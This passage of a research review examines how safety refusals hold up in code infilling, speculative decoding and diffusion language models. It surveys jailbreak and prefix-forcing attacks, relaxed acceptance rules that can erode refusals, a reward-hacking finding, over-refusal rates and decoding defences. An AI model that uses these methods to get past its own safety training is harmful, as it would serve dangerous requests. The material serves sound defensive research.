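Much of the gap in refusal rates between requests in words and code completion seems to come from explicit terms, such as the name of an attack. When the request only described what the code should do, the refusal rate was 28.43%, less than twice the rate for completion. Llama-3-8B refused completion more often than it refused such descriptions.

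Chen and colleagues sent the completion task as a chat message, with a placeholder where the code was missing and usually a comment describing the missing part, so their results don't test true infilling. The models read the whole request inside their usual template and could open their answers with a refusal. The same was true of the translation task, which the models refused even less often. The low refusal rates therefore can't come from a missing template header or from the lack of an opening in which to refuse. More likely, the models often failed to recognise the code as malicious or treated the task as routine editing.

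The scoring also makes completion look somewhat worse, because it counts any completion as harmful, even if the new lines are harmless by themselves. The missing part averaged only 3.8 lines. The rule is reasonable if the finished program is what matters, but it is stricter than counting only the cases where the model added something dangerous.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that refusals become rarer as the code gets longer. However, their percentages for the six length ranges add up to 100 in each task, so they seem to be each range's share of the task's refusals rather than the refusal rate within that range. A range with few requests would have a low percentage whatever its refusal rate.

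It is unclear whether training on code weakens safety in general. Llama-2-13B refused 48.84% of all RMCBench requests and CodeLlama-13B only 30.66%, although Rozière and colleagues had reused Llama 2's safety data to train CodeLlama. But *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested many models with harmful programming requests and found that the code-specific models didn't stand out.

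Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing infilling. They used SAL, a benchmark of attacks meant to make completion tools produce harmful output. The attacks have two levels, one direct and one more complex. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at each level.

| Model family | Base model, infilling format | Aligned model, search-and-replace format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 100.0% / 97.5% | 13.8% / 20.0% |
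| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.2% / 95.4% | 5.5% / 7.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their format lets completion tools inherit the safety training of chat models. The aligned models kept much of their safety on a completion task, but both the model and the format differ between the table's columns, so the table can't show how much each contributes. The missing test is of an aligned model in the infilling format. If it scored near 100%, the format would be enough to remove the effect of safety training, and if it scored near 10%, the format would hardly matter.

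In the search-and-replace format, the model works inside a chat and begins its answer by copying the code it will change. It can instead start with a refusal, as it learned to do in chat training. The low attack rates are therefore what we would expect whether safety alignment is shallow or deep.

Zhang and colleagues' table also lists GitHub Copilot, at 98.8% and 99.4%. The original study, *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* (2024), reported 99.4% and 41.3% for its two levels. Their comparison of base and aligned models doesn't depend on the Copilot figures, but the difference is a reason not to treat 99% as a settled rate for commercial tools.

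Another experiment shows how much the header can matter when the text stays the same. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, wrote text that encouraged a model to comply and placed it either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In recent safety-aligned models, the text raised the attack success rate by 2.8% to 5.0% in the user's message and by 34.6% to 41.4% in the model's answer. They conclude that plain text-completion interfaces are a weak point because the caller controls everything the model reads. Infilling endpoints also give the caller this control, but they fix the ending of the text as well, which the experiment did not, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

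Newer work on code models still scores whole answers. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), for instance, reports rates of harmful code and a drop in average over-refusal across five models from 10.52% to 2.73% after its safety training. These rates can't show at which token a model turned towards refusing or complying.

### Two possible explanations and how to separate them

If aligned models turn out to refuse less during infilling, there are two likely explanations. Safety training may have changed mainly the opening of an answer, which an infilled passage lacks. In that case, training would also need to act on later tokens. Or safety training may have affected the model's behaviour only in chat format, so that infilling still works as it did in the base model. In that case, adding some safety examples in the infilling format might be enough.

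A useful experiment would compare an aligned model with its base model on harmful programs that are each missing a few lines. Researchers would present each program both as a chat request for only the missing lines and in infilling format, with the same code between markers. In each format, they would compute the KL divergence between the two models at every token of the same prepared middle. The chat version would need to include the code too, because RMCBench suggests that replacing words with code reduces refusals by itself.

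The test would need harmless programs as a control, since chat training also changes style and formatting. Suppose the divergence at the first token of the middle is 1.2 for harmful programs and 0.3 for harmless ones in chat format, but 0.3 for both in infilling format. The extra 0.9 for harmful programs would then appear only in chat. If harmful programs showed extra divergence in both formats, safety training would have affected infilling too.

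A flat curve in infilling format wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict it. To separate them, researchers would have to restore the opening without restoring the chat format. They could choose gaps where ordinary prose fits, such as a description at the top of a function. The aligned model should start refusing there more often than the base model if the missing opening is the cause, but the two should behave alike if safety training has no effect in infilling format.

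Placing the infilling markers inside the chat template would make the test less clean, because the template's header restores both the familiar format and a place to refuse. The models in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* are more suitable in one respect, because they learned to fill the middle with a rationale and a function body, which leaves room for prose. Researchers would first have to check that these models still refuse in ordinary chat.

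KL divergence could also miss a small but repeated chance of breaking off, so the experiment should record the probability of the end-of-text token and of a refusal at each position. A probe on the marker for the middle could test whether the model recognises harm. If the probe detected harm while the model completed the program, the problem would be that recognising harm doesn't lead the model to refuse, as *Any-Depth Alignment* found for long chat answers.

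The aligned model must also be able to infill well, because a model that fails to complete harmless programs would look safe on harmful ones only because it lacks the ability. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek-Coder base model scored 84.6% on one infilling test, while the instruction-tuned version, which received the task as an ordinary prompt, scored 39.4%.

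Researchers can compute the exact KL divergence from a base model with open-weight models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Alibaba released in both base and instruction-tuned versions. DeepSeek's infilling interface returns the log-probabilities of at most 20 tokens at each position, which is enough to see whether a refusal or an early ending is likely, but not to compute the exact divergence.

### What would count as a correct refusal?

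The simplest refusal would be for the model to leave the middle empty by writing the end-of-text token immediately. This fits the format and adds nothing harmful to the file. *A2D* (2025) trains diffusion models to respond similarly, by filling a harmful blank with end tokens.

But in ordinary infilling, that token means the two sides now join up. A programmer who gets an empty suggestion can't tell whether the model refused, failed or found nothing missing. Evaluators have the same difficulty. RMCBench classes empty output as "unclear", not as a refusal. *Think Before You Code* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts responses by whether they contain harmful content and whether they contain a warning, and a response with neither usually counts as a failure to do the task.

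Rewarding empty answers could also teach a model to avoid work. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write secure code and found that models learned to score well by leaving out code, since an answer without code is never insecure. They then gave a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for insecure code. Refusing still earns a higher reward on average whenever the model's chance of writing secure code is below 80%. A developer who rewarded empty middles would need to set the reward for them carefully and include many gaps that are harmless to fill.

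A code comment explaining that the model won't complete this part would be easier to notice, and the program might still run. But comments don't work in some places, such as inside a quoted string, and they stay in the file until someone deletes them. The model could also write the comment and then the harmful code. The scheme in *Think Before You Code* would classify this as harmful code with a warning, but a search for refusal phrases would wrongly count it as safe. Training only the first words of the comment would therefore recreate the shallow refusal inside the comment.

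The clearest way to refuse the programmer is probably a message outside the text, with the file left unchanged. A model in plain infilling format cannot send one, because everything it writes goes into the gap. The editor could run a separate classifier, or the model could use a format that separates edits from other text. Search-and-replace already comes close, since software can apply the edit blocks and show anything else as a message. An evaluator could then count refusals directly, and the end-of-text token would keep its usual meaning.

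## Can speculative decoding weaken or move a refusal?

Unlike infilling, speculative decoding keeps the usual left-to-right order, but it adds a second model. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them. Checking several tokens at once can take a large model about as long as writing one, so the answer appears sooner if most of the proposals pass. But the draft model may have much weaker safety training than the target. If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a draft model that usually opens with "Sure" might seem able to start a harmful answer.

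Speculative decoding can't weaken or move a refusal if it uses the original checking rule. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) showed that this rule leaves the target model's output distribution unchanged, whatever the draft model proposes.

### Why the draft doesn't change the output

Let p(v) be the target model's probability for token v at a given position, and q(v) the draft model's. Each round has four steps.

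1. The draft model writes K tokens, sampling each one from q.
2. The target model computes p at all K positions, and at the position after them, in a single pass.
3. The software goes through the proposed tokens from left to right and accepts each with probability min(1, p(v)/q(v)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepts all K tokens, it draws one extra token from p.

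Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, gives a short version of the proof. A token v can enter the output in two ways. The draft may propose it and the software accept it, which happens with probability

q(v) × min(1, p(v)/q(v)) = min(p(v), q(v)).

Or the software may reject the proposal and draw v as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q), which equals Σ max(0, p − q). The replacement distribution divides by this same sum, so the two cancel and leave max(0, p(v) − q(v)). Adding the two cases gives

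min(p(v), q(v)) + max(0, p(v) − q(v)) = p(v).

The same argument applies at the next position, given the tokens already in place, and so on through the whole response.

Suppose the target model opens its answer to a harmful request with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while the draft model puts most of its probability on "Sure".

| | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Target, p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
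| Draft, q | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of acceptance if proposed | 1 | 0.125 |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total in the output | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The draft model's preference only slows generation. The software accepts 30% of the draft model's proposals here. If that rate held at every position and the draft model proposed four tokens per round, each round would produce about 1.4 tokens on average, compared with 3.4 at an 80% acceptance rate.

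The proof also applies after a harmful opening. A target model whose safety training is shallow, in the sense of Qi and colleagues, will continue from such an opening exactly as often as it would without the draft model. Even if a safer draft model proposes a refusal at the fiftieth token, a target model that gives that refusal a probability of 0.001 will still produce it only about once in a thousand times.

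### A test at temperature zero

Real software could still have bugs or shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. At temperature zero, a model always writes its most likely token. The software therefore accepts a proposed token if it is the target model's most likely token, and otherwise replaces it with the token that is.

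The core study has 16,783 samples from three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with target models of up to 3 billion parameters. Its 953 prompts include 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, and tests of bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. An expansion added 48,072 samples with other draft models, random seeds and number formats.

The most direct test used a deliberately harmful draft. Kadadekar took Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and trained it with DPO on 12,800 preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, against 93% for the normal version. Paired with the 3-billion-parameter Llama target, the two drafts gave byte-identical output on all 4,006 samples, and the target refused 79% of the AdvBench requests in both cases. (The samples are the 953 prompts under two acceptance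 rules, plus 420 safety prompts at five draft lengths.)

This is what the theory predicts at temperature zero, and Kadadekar presents it as a check on the software, not a discovery. Comparing the two drafts' acceptance rates would be a useful further check. A harmful draft should have more of its proposals rejected, so a lower acceptance rate for that draft would confirm that the software was using it.

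Kadadekar also compared refusal rates with and without speculative decoding. The measure of effect size was Cohen's h,

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. By convention, an absolute value below 0.2 is trivial. The largest value for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, which corresponds to a fall from 79 refusals in 100 to 78. Even this came from a run with a different number format, and the draft was the usual one. In all the matched AdvBench comparisons that kept the original format, h was exactly zero.

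A non-significant result doesn't show that two rates are equal, because a small sample can miss a real difference. Kadadekar therefore added an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the rates differ by at least three percentage points. To pass, a comparison has to rule out both an increase and a decrease of that size or larger under speculative decoding, each with its own test. In the core study, 25 of 27 comparisons passed. In the other two, both on general knowledge, the observed difference was zero, but the usual formula for the error failed.

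This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kadadekar estimates that a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points, yet one observed difference of 2.7 points counts as passing the three-point test. Passing would require a standard error below about 0.2 points, which is hardly possible with 120 different prompts. The byte-identical outputs are much better evidence that the draft had no effect.

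### Why some outputs still differed

In the core study, 267 of 2,859 outputs (9.34%) differed by at least one byte from what the target model generated alone. The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format fp16, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding 2 once gives 2,050.

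Checking several tokens in one pass can change the order of such additions. On a laptop, Chordiya gave a model the same text and processed the last five tokens either together or one at a time. The raw scores shifted by up to about 0.1, enough to change the model's first choice when the top two tokens had almost the same probability. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. Rounding could also explain why the outputs with the two drafts were identical, since both runs checked tokens in batches of the same planned size.

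Only 10 of the 267 altered outputs received a different safety label, or 0.35% of all comparisons. Switching from fp16 to bf16, another 16-bit format, changed many more outputs. According to Kadadekar's detailed results, between 36% and 53% of outputs stayed identical, although the abstract gives that range as the share that changed. Refusal rates on AdvBench changed by at most one point.

Rounding could in principle turn a refusal into compliance if the two openings were almost equally likely. But it isn't inherently biased toward harmful responses, and it can also occur without a draft model, for instance when a server processes several users' requests together.

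### What the test leaves open

The study covers one serving program, two model families and mostly small models. Kadadekar also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter draft model, and the pair refused 83.9% of 700 AdvBench samples. Kadadekar didn't run the large model alone, so we can't tell from this figure whether speculative decoding changed the refusal rate. The 700 samples come from only 100 prompts, each run in seven settings, so they are less informative than 700 separate requests.

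Temperature zero is a larger limitation, since chat services often sample from the model's probabilities. The proof covers sampling, and vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation describes tests that check whether its sampler converges to the target distribution, up to the limits of hardware precision. Chordiya compared about 9,200 tokens per method at temperature 1 and found no detectable difference in how often each token appeared. But those prompts were ordinary instructions, and overall token counts would hardly reveal a change in rare refusals.

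*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a matched comparison on larger models, using seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. With plain speculative decoding, the average attack success rate stayed at 65% for Qwen3-32B and went from 51% to 50% for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. This agrees with the proof, though a test of this size could miss small differences.

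### Relaxed acceptance rules

The guarantee depends on the exact rule, and some systems relax it to gain speed or simplicity. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used variant that replaces a rejected token with an ordinary draw from p. Leviathan and colleagues proposed a "lenience" setting l, between 0 and 1, which raises the acceptance probability to min(1, p/(l × q)). Typical acceptance relaxes the rule further by accepting any proposed token whose probability under the target exceeds a threshold, which depends on how uncertain the target's prediction is. Modular's *max.pipelines.speculative* documentation lists typical acceptance as a rule developers can select.

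A calculation shows how these rules could affect a refusal. The first column uses the example above, in which the target model opens with "Sure" 10% of the time and the draft model 80% of the time. The second column uses the earlier example of a model that has a 1% chance of breaking off to refuse at each token of a harmful answer, paired with a draft model that never breaks off but otherwise agrees with it.

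| Rule | Chance of opening with "Sure" | Chance of refusing within the next 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 10% | 63% |
| Redraw from p | 17% | 1% |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Typical acceptance, threshold 0.09 | 80% | 0% |

With the exact rule, the software rejects the draft's continuation 1% of the time and replaces each rejected continuation with a refusal. If it redraws from p instead, only 1% of those replacements are refusals, so the chance of a refusal at each token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The other two rules always accept the draft's continuation.

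The two columns differ because these rules limit how much a token's probability can rise but not how much it can fall. Redrawing from p can at most double the probability, and lenience can multiply it by at most 1/l. If a well-trained target model opens with "Sure" once in a thousand responses, both rules (with l = 0.5) keep that to at most twice in a thousand, and typical acceptance with this threshold would reject "Sure". But any of the three could remove the small chance, repeated at later tokens, that the model returns to refusing after it starts to comply. Relaxed acceptance could therefore make a model's alignment shallower while barely changing its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests.

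There seems to be no published test of this. Kadadekar did include typical acceptance, and found that at most four of 953 answers per model pair changed their safety score, in no consistent direction. But the test ran at temperature zero, where typical acceptance is hardly relaxed because a token must still nearly match the target model's first choice. At that temperature the target model also always writes its first choice, so a refusal with a 1% chance would never appear. A better test would sample answers after forced openings of different lengths, using a draft model that rarely refuses.

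### Accepting whole reasoning steps

SpecReason, a method for reasoning models, checks whole reasoning steps instead of individual tokens. The draft model writes a step, the target model scores it from 0 to 9, and the software keeps the step if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the target writes the step itself. An accepted step is entirely the draft's text, even if the target would almost never have written it.

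Xu and colleagues also measured attack success with this method. Their scoring prompt covers only whether a step is factually correct and follows logically, and a harmful step can easily meet both criteria.

| Target and draft | Target alone | Speculative decoding | SpecReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 1.7B draft | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, 4B draft | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| DeepSeek 70B, 8B draft | 51% | 50% | 57% |

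The direction of the change seems to depend on the draft, as one would expect when the draft writes much of the reasoning. For the DeepSeek model, the largest rise was in the success rate of an attack that manipulates the model's safety reasoning, from 46% to 74%. That test had only 50 prompts, and the average differences of two to six points are also too small to be certain of. Still, SpecReason changed the results more than plain speculative decoding did. With SpecReason, refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 8% for Qwen3-32B with the smaller draft and fell from 3% to 0% for DeepSeek.

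### Using the draft to make the target safer

If a draft model can influence the output, developers can also choose one that is safer than the target model. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to refuse even after a harmful start. They then used it as the draft model for larger models that lacked this ability.

Their method, SSD, deliberately gives up the guarantee. It chooses each token from a blend of the two models,

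F(v) = p(v) + α (q(v) − p(v)),

where α sets the influence of the small model. Suppose that, after a forced opening, the large model gives 0.9 to a token that continues the harmful answer and 0.1 to one that begins a refusal, while the small model has these the other way round. With α = 0.3, the scores are 0.66 and 0.34, and the answer continues. With α = 0.8, they are 0.26 and 0.74, and the model refuses.

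A high α all the time would make the large model less capable, so SSD adjusts it during the answer. After every seven tokens, it computes the match ratio, the share of those tokens that the small model proposed and the blend accepted. On ordinary requests the two models tend to agree. SSD then uses a low α and mostly considers tokens that both models rank highly. When the ratio is low, it treats the request as risky, raises α, and considers the top tokens of either model, so that a refusal can win even if the large model ranks it far down. (The pseudocode in the appendix has this switch the wrong way round.)

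The table shows the share of answers that were harmful after a 20-token forced opening, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test. For comparison, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the large models directly to recover from harmful starts.

| Model | Harmful: no defence | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: SSD | GSM8K: no defence | GSM8K: fine-tuned | GSM8K: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
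| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | – | 5.5% | 32.3% | – | 26.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 24.6% | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 81.8% | 10.3% | 75.2% |

So a small model can pass on much of its ability to recover, with some loss of accuracy in mathematics. The share of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama-2-7B wrongly refused barely changed according to a language-model judge, from 20.0% without a defence to 20.8% with SSD. A search for refusal phrases showed a larger rise, from 26.8% to 30.4%. SSD also reduced the time per token by 8% to 29%.

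The match ratio is an indirect sign of risk, since two models can also disagree because of style or ability. It can also miss an attack that works on both models. On Vicuna, SSD cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 80% to 18%, while SafeDecoding, which uses a full-size expert, cut it to 4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SSD did less well here because TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style.

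Xu and colleagues' SafeSpec adds a small trained classifier to SpecReason. The classifier uses the target model's hidden state at the end of each proposed step to score the step's safety, so SafeSpec doesn't rely on disagreement between the draft and target models. If the score is too low, the software removes the step, inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary, and has the draft model generate 20 alternatives. It then keeps the one with the highest safety score.

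Even if each alternative has only a small chance of being safe, at least one of the 20 may well be, and the reminder is meant to raise that chance. Removing either the alternatives or the reminder made the defence much weaker.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: attacks succeeding | Qwen3-32B: harmless requests refused | DeepSeek 70B: attacks succeeding | DeepSeek 70B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
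| Target alone | 65% | 1% | 51% | 3% |
| SafeSpec without the reminder | 44% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| SafeSpec with one alternative | 27% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| Full SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 7% | 12% |
| Refuse at the first alarm | 1% | 73% | 2% | 64% |

The last row suggests that the classifier raises many false alarms and that the new samples correct most of them. But Xu and colleagues report an average of only 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt for Qwen3-32B. At that rate, no more than 32% of the prompts could have triggered an alarm, which is hard to reconcile with a 73% refusal rate. The classifier's training data also included one of the seven attack types and 50 XSTest prompts. Xu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training, but results on those two tests may still be somewhat too favorable.

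SafeSpec can interrupt a harmful answer at any step, so it doesn't depend on a refusal in the first few tokens. It rarely intervened on ordinary mathematics and science questions, and Qwen3-32B ran 2.06 times as fast as it did without a draft. Under attack, it intervened an average of 3.81 times per prompt, and generation slowed to 0.87 times the normal speed.

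## Where does refusal sit in models that fill in text in any order?

With speculative decoding, the model still fixes the first tokens of an answer first. A diffusion language model instead starts with every token blank and can, in principle, fill them in any order. Researchers can use such a model to test whether a refusal depends on the tokens at the start of the answer or on the tokens that the model fixes first.

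### How masked diffusion works

Most of the safety research concerns masked diffusion models. As Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) explain in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, training replaces random tokens in a text with blanks. At noise level t, each token is kept with probability αₜ and otherwise becomes a blank. The model learns to predict the missing tokens from those that remain on either side.

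To answer a request, the software places a fixed number of blanks after it and runs a series of denoising steps.

1. The model predicts a token for every blank in a single pass and gives each prediction a probability.
2. The software commits the predictions with the highest probabilities.
3. The other positions stay blank, and the next step starts from the partly filled text.

The table shows a made-up answer of six tokens, with two commitments per step.

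| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions in step 1 | I (0.95) | cannot (0.50) | help (0.60) | with (0.55) | that (0.40) | . (0.90) |
| Text after step 1 | I | □ | □ | □ | □ | . |
| Predictions in step 2 | | cannot (0.55) | help (0.85) | with (0.80) | that (0.65) | |
| Text after step 2 | I | □ | help | with | □ | . |
| Predictions in step 3 | | cannot (0.60) | | | that (0.95) | |
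| Text after step 3 | I | cannot | help | with | that | . |

Whether this is a refusal depends on the second word, since the text after step 2 could still become "I can help with that." That word is near the start of the answer but among the last that the software fills in, whereas left-to-right generation always produces it second.

In the standard method, a committed token never changes, and all later predictions depend on it. If the safety examples are complete refusals, as they usually are for left-to-right models, blanking out random tokens only teaches the model to restore a refusal from pieces of the same refusal. The model gets no examples of recovering from pieces of a harmful answer.

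Many systems also divide the answer into blocks. The model fills the blanks inside a block in any order but finishes each block before it starts the next. If the whole answer is one block, the order is free, and if each block is one token, the order is strictly left to right. With block sizes in between, the model still fills early positions before later ones, at least roughly.

### Current diffusion models

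Diffusion models are now commercial products. Inception released Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. According to the company's *Diffusion at Scale* (2026), the model outperforms the left-to-right models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and writes over 1,000 tokens per second. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) also lists Gemini Diffusion, Seed Diffusion, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and LLaDA, which now has a 100-billion-parameter version.

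DiffusionGemma has open weights and 25.2 billion parameters. Google DeepMind made it by training the finished Gemma 4 chat model further, so it probably inherited many of that model's refusals. It writes in blocks of 256 tokens. According to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), each block starts as random tokens rather than blanks, and every step keeps the predictions with low uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Unlike in a masked model, a filled position can therefore still change.

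Other designs differ more from the scheme in the table. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) lists built-in error correction among the building blocks of recent open models. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes a revival of methods that work with continuous values instead of discrete tokens.

The safety experiments used older and mostly smaller models, mainly LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, both from 2025. The results may not hold for Mercury 3 or DiffusionGemma.

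### Early in the text and early in time

*Beyond Token Positions* first looked at ordinary refusals. LLaDA-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of the requests in StrongREJECT, and 97.4% of its safe answers followed the same apologetic pattern. In both LLaDA and Dream, "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction for a blank in the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

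The findings about position and order may not be separate. *Where to Start Alignment* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) tracked the order in which LLaDA filled 128-token answers over 32 steps. The average position of newly committed tokens rose almost in a straight line for both harmless and harmful requests. Dream and a third model, MMaDA, also filled their answers largely from left to right. A model that fills from left to right at a steady rate fills the first 8% of positions in the first 8% of steps, so observing the order in which it fills tokens can't separate the effect of position from that of order.

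*Beyond Token Positions* separated them by writing a short phrase, either compliant or a refusal, at one of five places in the 128 blanks before the first denoising step. The model then filled in the rest. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT requests that got a harmful answer, as judged by the classifier Llama Guard 3.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | 12.5% in | 25% in | 50% in | 75% in |
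|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliant | 1.29% | 93.93% | 71.88% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream-Instruct, compliant | 1.92% | 74.12% | 31.63% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

The phrase was committed equally early in generation in every column, so if only the order of commitment mattered, each row would be flat after the first column. No row is, so position clearly matters, and the start of the answer matters most. Position isn't the only factor, though, because a compliant phrase three quarters of the way through LLaDA's answer still raised the harmful rate from 1.29% to 29.71%.

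The refusal rows offer the most interesting comparison with left-to-right models. A left-to-right model writes its first 95 tokens without access to the 96th. LLaDA's base model had access to a refusal placed at that position, and its harmful rate fell by more than half. The refusal apparently changed what the model wrote before it as well as after it. Some of the fall could also come from the judge, Llama Guard 3, if it tends to pass answers that contain a refusal somewhere.

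*Beyond Token Positions* concludes that early commitments affect safety substantially wherever they stand in the text. That is fair for LLaDA but too strong for Dream, where a compliant phrase in the second half of the answer raised the harmful rate by only about three percentage points, and a refusal three quarters of the way in lowered the base model's rate by only six. Part of the decline with position may also occur because later phrases leave less room for harmful text. A compliant phrase at token 96 has about 30 tokens after it, while one at the start has the whole answer.

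### Changing the step

All the phrases in that experiment came before the first step, so it shows the effect of position but not of time. A second experiment in *Beyond Token Positions* varied the time. The researchers drew 100 harmful prompts from four test conditions, some of which included an attack, and picked a step between the first and the sixty-fourth. If "sorry" or "can't" was the leading prediction for any blank at that step, the software immediately filled in the word there. Otherwise generation continued unchanged.

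Early commitments lowered the base models' rates of harmful responses, but after about step 8 the rates rose back towards their usual level. In the aligned models, early commitments kept the rate low, but this benefit had mostly disappeared by steps 16 to 32.

This shows that late refusal words help less, but not exactly why. By step 32 the first positions may already hold other tokens, so a late refusal word would often appear further into the text. The intervention also does nothing when no blank has a refusal word as its top prediction, which may be more common by then.

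In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on LLaDA using jailbreak prompts. They always put "Sorry" in the first position of the answer and varied only the step at which they inserted it, from 1 to 32 out of 64. The earlier they inserted the word, the more it reduced harmful answers, and an early insertion reduced them by about 22.6 percentage points more than one midway through. Since the position never changed, this difference must come from the order in which the tokens were filled in. The likely reason is that many other tokens are already in place by the middle of the process, and if they belong to a compliant answer, adding "Sorry" does little to change it.

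### Refusal words that appear and then disappear

Early refusal words help, so *Beyond Token Positions* also examined why a model sometimes fails to commit them. To list refusal tokens, the researchers first compared the aligned and base versions of each model over the first eight steps and eight positions. They kept the tokens whose probability had increased most with alignment, then removed any that were also common in answers to programming tasks.

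They counted a refusal signal if a refusal token became the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions, even briefly. Persistence is the longest run of consecutive steps before commitment in which the refusal tokens' total probability stayed above a level typical of harmless requests.

| Answers | Refusal signal appeared | Refusal token committed | Average persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98.0% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
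| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98.0% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96.0% | 2.0% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

On this measure, almost every unsafe answer contained the beginnings of a refusal at some point. That would mean that the models usually detect harm, but other continuations then displace the refusal. Similarly, *Any-Depth Alignment* found that left-to-right models keep writing while their hidden states indicate harm.

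However, the measure is easy to satisfy. LLaDA's list includes "but", "information" and "provide" alongside "sorry" and "cannot", and it is enough for one such word to be the most likely choice at one blank for one step. The difference in persistence is better evidence, because it requires the refusal tokens to keep their probability for several steps, but it is still only a correlation. Requests that produce unsafe answers differ from those that produce refusals, and the refusal signal may be weaker because the harmful requests were better disguised.

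Some information about the outcome exists even earlier. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's initial leaning towards safety from its predictions at step 0, when the whole answer is still blank. Similarly, in ordinary chat models, a probe can often predict a refusal before the first word.

### Committing refusals sooner

*Beyond Token Positions* turned these findings into a decoding method called Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, or RAEC. It needs no training. At each of the first eight steps, the software checks the blanks among the first eight positions. Let m_ref be the total probability of the refusal tokens at a blank and m_cmp the total for a short list of compliant words. RAEC requires

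m_ref ≥ τ and m_ref ≥ m_cmp + 0.001,

and at least one refusal token must be among the ten most likely tokens. If a blank meets these conditions for three steps in a row, the software commits its most likely refusal token. It does this at most twice per answer.

The threshold τ is 0.0059 for LLaDA and 0.0022 for Dream, so RAEC can commit a refusal word with a probability below 1%, as long as compliant words have even lower probability. This strongly favors refusal, although the requirement of three consecutive steps filters out brief signals.

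The table shows harmful-response rates on three sets of harmful requests, each with and without DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models.

| Test | LLaDA | LLaDA with RAEC | Dream | Dream with RAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| StrongREJECT, DIJA | 8.63% | 6.71% | 3.83% | 0.96% |
| JailbreakBench | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.00% | 0.00% |
| JailbreakBench, DIJA | 8.00% | 6.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |
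| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench, DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |

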